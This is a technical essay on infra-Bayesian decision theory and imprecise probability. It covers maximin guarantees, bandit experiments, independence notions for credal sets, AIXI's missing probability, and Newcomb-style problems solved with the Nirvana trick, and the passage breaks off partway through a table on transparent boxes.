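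A precise Bayesian can accept all of this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, H guarantees 0.4 a round, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200. If she gives H a probability of 0.9, then under her prior the algorithm has an expected total of at least 0.9 × (4,000 − 200) = 3,420. She doesn't have to believe in an opponent or give up her prior. If she can calculate the best policy under her prior, she will prefer it, since its expected total is at least as high. But that calculation may be infeasible, and then it is sensible to use an algorithm with a proven minimum, treating the credal sets as a design specification for it.

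### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems without states. As a check, the researchers gave the agent a single a-measure containing an ordinary prior. On four standard two-armed bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

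Their next test used the two arms above, with chances of 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2 that could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed region. Such an agent may pull arm 1 every time, and it then loses 0.5 a round if the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. But the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull arm 2. They also measure regret against the arm that is actually better, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret can grow by 0.3 a round forever, whereas it would be zero against Kosoy's benchmark.

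In the last and more informative experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000 if the world is risky, but not if it is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but puts "safe" and "risky" in a set without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action that looks best to them at the time.

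| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior does terribly, while one with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes it pull the worse arm almost every time.

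The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If α is the probability that the world is risky, a pull of the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10α, against 0.3 for the other arm. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better, and ignored what she might learn from pulling it, would avoid it whenever α was above 4%. The experiment tried only α = 1% and α = 99%, so it shows the danger of being confident that the world is safe, but a Bayesian doesn't have to be confident of that. The settings are also tiny, with two arms, no states and a handful of hypotheses, and the researchers leave larger problems to future work.

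### From a guarantee to a norm

In the discussion under the 2020 introduction, Shah asked why the theory had to use worst-case reasoning. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results after some adjustments, and Kosoy agreed that it could in Newcomb's problem. Risk aversion didn't seem a sufficient reason to Shah, because people's risk aversion looks quite different from worst-case reasoning.

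Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning provides guarantees like the one above and best-case reasoning does not. A best-case reasoner choosing between a sure 4 and a bet worth between 3 and 7 takes the bet because it might be worth 7, but the only guarantee this gives her is that she can expect no more than 7.

This answers Shah's question, but almost by definition, because maximin picks the policy with the highest guaranteed expected utility. It doesn't explain why an agent should want the highest guarantee rather than a slightly lower one with much better prospects in most environments.

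Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want can take infra-Bayesian form. The theorem concerns a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every environment. Under mild conditions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose maximin policy is the one that meets the strictest achievable requirement. Someone who would accept a slightly lower guarantee in exchange for better prospects can include that preference in the list. If the theorem is right, maximin can express many attitudes to risk, which makes it more useful to an engineer but less of a norm, since the substantive choice is which requirements to list.

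### Assuming the worst only of the unknowable

Another participant objected that choices should not be based on worst cases. In the worst case he might have a stroke and die in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose policies by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. A hypothesis in its prior can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this will plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what it doesn't know and can't learn.

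Appel added that hypotheses don't affect an agent's choices if it is doomed under them whatever it does. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to an ordinary bandit and 5% to "anything may happen, including a meteor", and a meteor would make every policy worth 0. Each policy is then worth 0.95 times its value in the bandit, so the agent ranks the policies as it would if the meteor were impossible.

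A harder case came from a reader who worried that the agent would destroy resources so that a hypothetical adversary could not use them. Suppose the agent can burn its spare energy or act normally:

| Action | World is normal | Adversary can use spare energy |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 |
| Burn the energy | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If these are two weighted hypotheses, the agent burns the energy only if the adversary's weight is above 0.625. If they are two members of one set, it burns the energy however far-fetched the adversary is, because 0.3 is better than 0.

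So the agent's sensible behaviour here comes from the Bayesian part of the theory. Kosoy's answer to the stroke objection works if the agent gives its hypotheses suitable weights and only unknowable matters go inside the sets. The risky-world experiment does not quite fit her description, because it puts "safe" and "risky" inside a set although an agent could find out which is true. Pulling the better arm 500 times without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the world was safe, since this would happen less than 1% of the time in a risky world. But a run of 100 rounds is too short for that test, and in a risky world the attempt would do great damage. What counts as unknowable therefore depends on how long the agent has and how much it can risk losing.

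### The Game of Drawers

The alignment researcher Nate Soares objected to exactly this division between two kinds of uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he argues that maximin treats one arbitrary part of an agent's uncertainty as hostile and gambles freely on the rest. In his Game of Drawers, the agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

| Drawer | In box 1 | In box 2 |
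|---|---|---|
| A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 |
| B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 |

The agent assigns no probability to which box she faces but accepts the odds inside each drawer. Drawer A has an expected value of $3 in box 1 and $5 in box 2, so its lower expectation is $3. Drawer B has a lower expectation of $2. Under maximin, she therefore picks drawer A, which gives her a 99% chance of losing $1,000 in either box. Soares expects that most people would choose B.

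The example shows that a high lower *expectation* does not protect against a bad *outcome*. Appel makes the same distinction when he insists that the goal is to maximize worst-case expected value, not worst-case value. A Bayesian who valued every dollar equally and was certain of box 1 would also choose A, despite the 99% chance of a loss. Soares thinks that caution belongs in the utilities. If losing $1,000 is bad enough to far outweigh the small chance of a fortune, drawer A has a low expected utility in both boxes, and the maximin agent and the Bayesian both choose B.

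Maximin is peculiar in that the agent gives up an expected $5 in box 2 to gain an expected $1 in box 1, without considering how likely each box is. A Bayesian with the same utilities would do this only if she gave box 1 a probability above 5/6. Soares thinks an agent has no good reason to separate uncertainty about the box from uncertainty about the gamble, since both are gaps in her knowledge. A defender can reply that she knows the odds of the gamble but not those of the box. Her evidence does differ in this way, but the difference does not show that she should act as if the box will be the worse one for her.

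The guarantee argument is weakest here, because Kosoy's theorem is about the long run and Soares's agent opens only one drawer. Even if the choice were repeated, the guarantee could take many rounds to matter. If the agent faced box 1 in every round, she would have to open drawer A about 100 million times before the typical random error in her average winnings fell to $1, the amount by which A beats B.

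### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which DiGiovanni brought up in his exchange with Kaarel, gives the answer Soares expects. In box 1, drawer B falls short of A by $1, and in box 2, A falls short of B by $5. The greatest regret is $5 for A and $1 for B, so the rule picks B.

The rule also does better on worst-case regret, the measure used to compare agents in the 2026 experiments. In the bandit with two intervals, an agent that always pulls arm 2 can lose 0.3 a round. One that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8 loses at most 0.1875 a round on average, provided the environment cannot predict its choices. It loses 5/8 of 0.3 when arm 1 is better by the largest possible margin, and 3/8 of 0.5 when arm 2 is. Maximin was not designed to minimize worst-case regret, so its lower figure in that experiment is partly luck.

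However, minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. If we add a drawer C that pays $9 in box 1 and nothing in box 2, the greatest regrets become $6 for A, $7 for B and $10 for C. The agent now chooses A over B because C is available, even though she doesn't choose C. Under maximin, A ranks above B with or without C.

Kosoy called minimax regret tempting, but said that it reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. The extra number in an a-measure allows this reduction. Attaching 7 to the distribution for box 1 and 0 to the one for box 2 makes the best drawer worth 10 in both. Drawer A is then worth 10 in box 1 and 5 in box 2, while drawer B is worth 9 in box 1 and 10 in box 2, so maximin picks B, as minimax regret did. But the 7 comes from the prizes on offer and gives no information about the boxes. A hypothesis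 that contains it is no longer simply a claim about the world, and it would have to change if someone added drawer C.

### Who Murphy is

Soares considers two Bayesian agents who would make the same choices as a maximin agent. Paranoid Perry believes that nature will settle the special part of his uncertainty against him. Cautious Caul thinks that all the possibilities are real parts of the world and cares only about the part where things go worst. Soares finds both unreasonable, because Perry stays certain of his belief whatever the evidence and Caul ignores most of what happens. Murphy is a fact about the world in Perry's case and a representation of the agent's values in Caul's.

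Appel rejects any such reading. For him, Murphy is only a personification of the minimum in the formula, and someone who reasons about Murphy's plans and resources will confuse hypotheses that are mathematically distinct. If nobody is working against the agent, it will do better than its guarantee. In one place, Kosoy describes the opponent as a mathematical representation of risk aversion towards uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify. In another, she describes him as a metaphor for features of the data's real source that are difficult or impossible to model. Her theorem holds whether the opponent represents an attitude or a limit on what the agent can model.

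Another reader took Murphy to stand for entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder, but noticed that disorder sometimes improves things. For example, a minefield left over from a war is worse than a wasteland. The minimum in the formula never improves anything, so treating Murphy as something physical leads the theory to make some false predictions.

Soares imagines a maximin agent answering that it isn't rich because nature hates it. An infra-Bayesian agent that plays the Game of Drawers many times need not give this answer, because it can include the hypothesis that box 2 turns up at least half the time. Under that hypothesis, drawer B guarantees an average of $6 and drawer A only $4, so if the hypothesis is true, a successful learner will eventually average at least about $6 a round. In a single game, the agent's choice depends on the weight it gave that hypothesis beforehand.

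## Two coins and a missing probability, where the reading changes the formula

Kosoy's theorem holds whatever Murphy represents, but it assumes the credal sets are already specified, and specifying them can require choosing a reading. Suppose two coins each have a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent considers them unrelated. She wants to know how likely they are to land the same way.

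One possibility is that each coin has a single fixed chance of heads, p for the first and q for the second, and that the tosses are independent. Then

$$P(\text{match}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Each bracket lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the probability of a match lies between 0.48 and 0.52.

Alternatively, "unrelated" may mean only that seeing the first coin leaves her range for the second unchanged. Let t be the probability that the first coin lands heads, a the probability that the second lands heads if the first did, and b the probability that it lands heads if the first landed tails. All three lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but a and b can differ. Then

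$$P(\text{match}) = t\,a + (1-t)(1-b).$$

This is a weighted average of two numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, so it lies in that range too. It reaches 0.4 when a is 0.4 and b is 0.6. For example, both coins landing heads and both landing tails might each have probability 0.2, and each mixed result 0.3. The coins then tend to land on opposite sides, but whatever the first one shows, the probability of heads on the second stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

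The difference can change her choice, for example between 4.5 for sure and a ticket that pays 10 on a match. The ticket's lower expectation is 4.8 on the first calculation and 4 on the second, so under the maximin rule she takes the ticket in the first case and the sure payment in the second.

The first notion is strong independence, and the second is epistemic irrelevance. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with both probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5. The minimum probability of a match is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 if each variable is epistemically irrelevant to the other. If only the first variable had to be irrelevant to the second, the minimum would be 0.45.

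Irrelevance can therefore hold in one direction and not the other. Suppose the agent judges only that the first coin is irrelevant to the second. If she then sees the second coin land heads, her range for the first widens to between 0.31 and 0.69. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, sees no reason to forbid this asymmetry and notes that people who draw diagrams of such relationships already care about the direction of the arrows. For the two coins, requiring irrelevance in both directions leaves the answer at 0.4 to 0.6, because the distribution that reaches 0.4 treats the coins alike.

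A credal set must contain the averages of its members, which complicates strong independence. If both chances are 0.4, the probability of two heads is 0.16, and if both are 0.6, it is 0.36. The average of these distributions gives each coin a probability of 0.5 but gives two heads 0.26 instead of 0.25, so the coins are not independent under the average. Strong independence therefore requires independence only at the extreme points of the set, which are the members that are not averages of others. The averages don't affect the range for a match, but they are awkward for Levi, who wanted states of belief to be convex. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, all members of a committee may agree that two propositions are independent, while the average of their opinions makes the propositions dependent. De Bock would rather keep only the distributions that make the coins independent,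 since each could be the correct one.

### Walley's argument for several definitions

Peter Walley and two colleagues argued that no single definition of independence suits every problem. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate this by describing different ways of drawing a ball from each of two urns. Suppose each urn holds four red balls, four white ones and two of unknown colour, so that red has the same range as heads did. Three of their stories, and the case where the contents are fixed and the draws separate, then give these probabilities that the colours match:

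| How the balls are drawn | Notion | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown procedure may link the two draws | Unknown interaction | 0 to 1 |
| The draws are independent, but the unknown balls are blank, and someone paints any that come up however he likes | Random set independence | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| The colour of the first ball decides which of two urns, possibly with different contents, supplies the second | Epistemic irrelevance | 0.4 to 0.6 |
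| The draws are independent and each urn's contents are fixed | Strong independence | 0.48 to 0.52 |

In the first two stories, seeing the first ball makes the agent less sure about the second. For example, if someone paints the blank balls after the draw, a red first ball widens the range for the second from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.31–0.69. Only the last two notions meet the intuitive requirement that learning about one draw should not change her uncertainty about the other.

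The four sets come from the same range for each urn, so she cannot choose among them from the ranges alone. According to Walley, she also has to know what the ranges describe and what she has judged about the connection. He also distinguished cases where the agent does not know the correct probability from cases where no precise probability exists. If each coin has one correct chance, every candidate joint distribution is a product of two chances, which leads to strong independence. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) links strong independence to sensitivity analysis, and describes epistemic irrelevance as a property of the whole set that no property of its members explains. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) adds that epistemic irrelevance does not in general have a sensitivity analysis interpretation, because the extreme distributions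 it allows need not make the variables independent.

On Walley's betting interpretation, epistemic irrelevance is the natural choice. The agent judges that seeing the first coin would not change the prices at which she would bet on the second. Couso and colleagues use the largest set that agrees with her judgements, so that she takes on no further commitments. This gives her a buying price of 4 for the ticket on a match. Strong independence would commit her to paying up to 4.8, although nothing she has said about her prices for either coin supports the extra 0.8.

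However, the reading does not always determine which notion of independence to use. Someone who takes the set to be a committee of opinions could use strong independence if every member thought the coins independent. In the story with two possible second urns, every urn has fixed contents and one correct chance of red, yet epistemic irrelevance is the right notion because of how the draw works. A critic of Walley could say that the agent needs to know more about the coins, not about what her probabilities mean. That is fair when she can find out how the coins work. But if she has little evidence about each coin, she still has to decide whether she should guard against a distribution that correlates them, and this depends on what she thinks the set is for.

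People also disagree about what independence should achieve. *What is a good notion of independence for choice functions?* (Van Camp, 2026) lists three ideas that a definition might capture: learning one variable should not change beliefs about the other, some representation should make the two independent, or an agent should not spend resources to see one variable before making a decision that depends only on the other. Ordinary independence satisfies all three for a single distribution, but the third can fail for a set under strong independence. Suppose the agent wins 10 if she calls the second coin correctly. Always calling heads has a lower expectation of 4, while calling whatever the first coin showed has a lower expectation of 4.8, so a maximin agent with no other way to randomize would pay up to 0.8 to see the first coin. The first coin tells her nothing about the second, but she can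 use it to randomize her call fairly evenly. Under epistemic irrelevance, copying the first coin also has a lower expectation of 4, so she would pay nothing.

An engineer might choose between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance for practical reasons. In a network of many variables, each with a credal set that depends on its neighbours, Mauá and colleagues show that some calculations are NP-hard under strong independence, so nobody expects to find a method that is efficient in every case. When the network is a tree, an efficient method exists under epistemic irrelevance. Strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance, so the set of distributions allowed by epistemic irrelevance contains the set allowed by strong independence, and a guarantee calculated from the larger set also holds for the smaller one. If the coins have fixed chances, 0.4 is still a valid lower limit for the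 probability of a match, but it is more cautious than necessary. Using 0.48 when the coins might be correlated could be a serious mistake.

In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, the distribution in one round can depend on everything that happened before, so they have the same structure as epistemic irrelevance. If an arm pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that two pulls give the same result can therefore be anywhere in that range.

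### AIXI and the missing probability

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an idealized learning agent that exchanges actions and observations with an unknown environment. Its prior covers a very broad class of environments that programs can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a simple mathematical description of general intelligence.

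AIXI's hypotheses are programs that make random choices and produce observations one at a time. A program may produce some observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all the programs that might do this, so AIXI's prior has to include them. A hypothesis may therefore give the next observation a probability of 0.5 of being 1 and 0.3 of being 0, with the other 0.2 missing. Mathematicians call such a hypothesis a semimeasure. If ν(x) is the probability it gives to a history that begins with x, the probability missing after x is

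$$L(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where the sum is over the possible next observations a.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that care about something other than reward. They then have to decide what value to assign to the missing probability. The usual reading is that it is the chance the agent dies. They propose instead that it represents total ignorance of what comes next. On this reading, each hypothesis becomes a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

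For example, suppose an action leads to utility 1 with probability 0.5 and to utility −1 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is missing, and 1 and −1 are the only possible utilities.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, valued at the best case | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.4 |
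| Rescaling the rest to total 1 | (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 | 0.25 |

An agent offered a sure 0.1 instead would take it only if it valued its ignorance at the worst case. Under rescaling, which Solomonoff proposed, the agent should ignore the missing probability as a defect in the predictions.

To calculate the worst case, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which is named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. An ordinary expected value can be calculated from the probability that the payoff f is at least b, for every level b. The Choquet integral does the same calculation with ν, even when its probabilities don't add up:

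$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db \;+\; \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[\nu(f \ge b) - 1\big]\,db.$$

In the example, for any b above −1 and up to 1, the payoff is sure to be at least b only with probability 0.5. The first integral therefore contributes 0.5, and the second contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 between −1 and 0. Below −1, the second integral contributes nothing, because every possible payoff is at least that high and the whole set of outcomes still has probability 1. The total is 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1995 that, for a class of functions that includes these semimeasures, the Choquet integral of a bounded payoff equals its lowest expected value over the corresponding credal set. An agent that maximizes the integral therefore uses the maximin rule.

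### When death and ignorance agree

The two readings give the same answer if the worst possible continuation is worth the same as death. Adding 1 to both payoffs in the example makes them 2 and 0. With death still worth 0, both readings then value the action at 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings agree for any standard AIXI agent whose possible rewards are never negative and include 0. For such an agent, the worst continuation of any history is zero reward from then on, which is worth the same as death.

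The readings can give very different results when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a perilous one that gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ.

| Policy | Missing part is death | Missing part is ignorance, worst case |
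|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose the perilous action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the missing probability represents death, the agent should act safely. If it represents ignorance, the lowest reward the agent considers possible is 1 at every later step, and counting those rewards adds another 2/3 to the perilous policy's value. The "pessimistic" agent is then more reckless, because its worst case is better than death. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would make it prefer the safe policy, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

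On the death reading, if every reward is below 0 and death is worth 0, the agent does best by dying as soon as possible. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter discussed this suicidal behaviour in 2016. If the missing probability is instead read as ignorance and the agent assumes the worst case, the missing part counts as the lowest possible rewards, so the agent has no such reason to seek it.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that, for payoffs that are never negative, the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which a history that ends has the utility of its worst continuation. This complicates the contrast between the readings, because the ignorant agent chooses exactly like an agent that believes it may die and assigns death that utility. We cannot tell from the formula which agent we are looking at, as with the agents who bet identically on Ellsberg's urn. The equality also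 means that a policy that was best at the start stays best as observations arrive, except in cases with probability 0, so this maximin agent avoids the change of mind that White's coin caused. The converse fails because a designer can give death a utility that no Choquet integral of this kind matches.

### What a computer can approximate

Wyeth and Hutter also found that the ignorance reading can make an agent's values easier to approximate. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of it that never decrease and converge to the correct value, although nobody may be able to tell how close the current estimate is. The probabilities in AIXI's hypotheses have this property, because running a program for longer can only reveal more of the observations it might produce. The value of an action may not have it:

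| Probability found so far of utility 1 | Probability found so far of utility −1 | Estimate, with death worth 0 | Estimate, with ignorance at the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

With death worth 0, the estimate falls when the agent finds that the program produces more of the bad outcome. Under ignorance, the agent has already counted everything it has not yet found as the worst outcome, so a discovery never lowers the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the semimeasure is and the utility function is nonnegative, lower semicomputable and continuous. (Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make little difference to the utility.) The value of the best policy is then lower semicomputable too. With death worth 0 and negative rewards, lower semicomputability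 does not hold in general.

The result doesn't directly improve existing methods for approximating AIXI, which need only a weaker property, but it can help to prove that a computable version of AIXI converges. It also gives no evidence about how to interpret the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they acknowledge that reading it as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. In the first example, ignorance supports only the range from 0 to 0.4, and choosing 0 from that range requires a separate argument for maximin.

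### Where interpretation enters

Once someone has chosen a formula, the mathematics doesn't favor any reading, just as it didn't for lower expectations. But the two cases count against the stronger claim that an agent can use the mathematics while ignoring what its terms mean. If she ignored their meaning, she wouldn't know whether to multiply the chances or what to do with the missing 0.2.

Someone who wants to keep the two apart could call this ordinary modelling. An engineer has to find out whether two parts of a bridge can fail together before calculating its strength, and she needs no philosophy of probability to do so. This reply works for the urns, where the way the balls are drawn determines the answer, but less well for AIXI. When a program stops producing observations, nothing in the program indicates whether the world has ended for the agent or the hypothesis merely makes no further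 predictions, so the designer has to decide which it means.

The designer could stipulate the missing part, choosing whatever makes the agent easiest to compute or safest to use. She would not need a complete account of what probabilities are, and two designers with different accounts could make the same stipulation. But she would still need to know how it affects the agent's behavior. In the perilous environment, it determines whether the agent keeps taking a 50% chance of ending the interaction.

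## Newcomb's problem and the kind of agent the theory describes

Wyeth and Hutter considered two meanings for the probability missing from a hypothesis: the agent's death and ignorance of what comes next. Infra-Bayesianism can also use missing probability to mark an event as impossible, which helps with problems in which something predicts the agent's actions.

Newcomb's problem is the best known of these. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega, the predictor from Bob's bet, always predicts correctly. It has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left that box empty otherwise.

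Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Taking both boxes doesn't change their contents and always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. A one-boxer should expect $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000, so it recommends one-boxing. Updateless decision theory chooses the policy that is best according to the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. Because Omega predicts the policy, this theory also recommends one-boxing.

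Evidential and updateless decision theory give different answers to a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs her $100, so she should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Updateless decision theory compares policies by their expected value before the toss, so under that theory she should pay.

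### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy told Filan that such problems are a special case of non-realizability. As with Bob's bet, a standard reinforcement learning hypothesis cannot directly represent the fact that Omega predicts the agent, so the infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows Omega to predict anything. Its set contains one environment where Omega predicted one-boxing and filled the box, another where Omega predicted two-boxing and left it empty, and all mixtures of the two.

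With this set alone, the agent two-boxes, because two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and one-boxing guarantees nothing. That is the wrong choice by updateless standards. Kosoy and Appel add a rule that if the agent's action contradicts the prediction, she goes to a state of infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.

| Choice | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lower expectation without Nirvana | Lower expectation with Nirvana |
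|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0, replaced by ∞ | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000, replaced by ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Any mixture that assigns nonzero probability to a wrong prediction has infinite expected reward, so it is never the worst case. An agent using the maximin rule therefore compares the two choices as if Omega were always right, and it one-boxes.

For other problems, the set contains one environment for every policy Omega might predict. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees heads also needs the extra number in an a-measure, which gives the value of the tails branch. If Omega predicted that she would pay, this number is $5,000, and paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. If Omega predicted that she would refuse, the number is 0, and so is the value of refusing. If her choice differs from the prediction, the result is Nirvana. She therefore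 pays, even though she has already seen the coin land heads.

Shah's best-case version, which Kosoy agreed works for Newcomb's problem, replaces Nirvana with an infinite punishment for contradicting the prediction. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 if Omega predicted it and −∞ if not, so its best case is $1,000,000. Two-boxing has a best case of $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. The punishment works only with best-case reasoning because, as Appel pointed out, a worst-case reasoner would value every policy at −∞ and have no reason to prefer one to another.

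The agent one-boxes because the calculation never selects a case in which Omega is wrong, not because of pessimism.

### Whether the agent believes in Nirvana

Under a literal reading of the hypothesis, contradicting Omega brings infinite reward. Kosoy defends this as consistent with everything the agent will observe. Omega never makes a wrong prediction, so the agent never finds out what would follow one. This makes the assumption harmless, but it also means the agent can have no evidence for it. She can still have evidence against the hypothesis as a whole if she one-boxes and finds the box empty, because Omega has then made a mistake and she has not gone to Nirvana.

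An agent who really expected infinite reward for surprising Omega would try to surprise it. Suppose she could toss a fair coin that Omega cannot predict, like the private coin that would have earned Ingrid money in the earlier bet, and one-box only on heads. Whatever Omega predicted, she would have an even chance of contradicting it, so her expected reward would be infinite. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by allowing only deterministic policies. An agent may still decide to use a coin, but the coin is then part of the environment, and the theory does not assume that it is fair or that Omega cannot read it.

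It therefore seems better to treat Nirvana as a formal device for expressing the claim that Omega is never wrong. Shah's version supports this, since an agent who expects infinite punishment can make the same choices for the same reason. Both agents believe that a wrong prediction will not happen.

Appel later wrote that the trick was no longer a "weird hack that happens to work" but followed directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics. He starts with a hypothesis about the whole history of the world, including what the agent does. To evaluate a policy, the agent updates on the fact that she follows it, which rules out every history in which she acts differently. Appel found that the most obvious way to perform this update treats the excluded histories as if they had the highest possible utility.

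Kosoy gave Filan a related explanation. If an event is impossible under a hypothesis, the set of distributions describing what happens after it is empty. Adding members to a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, so by convention the minimum of an empty set is +∞. By the same reasoning, the maximum of an empty set is −∞, which gives Shah's infinite punishment. The sign of the infinity comes from the decision rule, so it isn't evidence about what would happen if Omega were wrong.

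### Gelb's version with contradictions

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with missing probability. She uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1, and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. She builds a hypothesis from closed, convex sets of contributions that contain every contribution smaller than one of their members. The degree to which a distribution belongs to such a "fuzzy" set is the largest number p, up to 1, for which p times the distribution is in the set.

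The model's state consists of the policy Omega has predicted and what the agent has observed so far. At the start of each round, Omega makes a new prediction, which can be any policy. If the agent acts as predicted, the ordinary probabilities of the problem determine what she observes next. If she does anything else, the only contribution left is zero, and that history stops.

Gelb measures outcomes as losses between 0 and 1, and the agent minimizes the maximum expected loss. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome and Murphy has a reason to avoid it.

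Her treatment of XOR blackmail shows how this works. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what she will do. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. In dollars, the expected losses are:

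| Policy on receiving the letter | He predicted paying | He predicted refusing | Greatest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 | 0, with 0.01 missing | 10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, with 0.99 missing | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | 10,000 |

The agent refuses to pay, as causal and updateless decision theory also recommend. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because someone who receives the letter and pays can infer that she has no termites. But a policy of paying leaves the chance of termites unchanged and only means that she gets the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is fine.

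A reader of Gelb's post noticed that missing probability is treated as the best outcome when using contributions, whereas the reader, like Wyeth and Hutter, treats it as the worst. In the AIXI example with 0.2 missing, the action was worth 0 to an ignorant agent who assumed the worst. If the missing probability represents a contradiction, it counts as utility 1 and the action is worth 0.4. Both approaches use maximin, so the difference comes entirely from what the missing probability means.

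### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

The method has trouble if the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Suppose Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that she will take only that box if she sees it is full. An agent who would do this gets $1,000,000. Her policy must also include a choice for the case where the box is empty.

| If empty | If full | Payoff when Omega is right | Payoff the model guarantees |
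|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-box | Two-box | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

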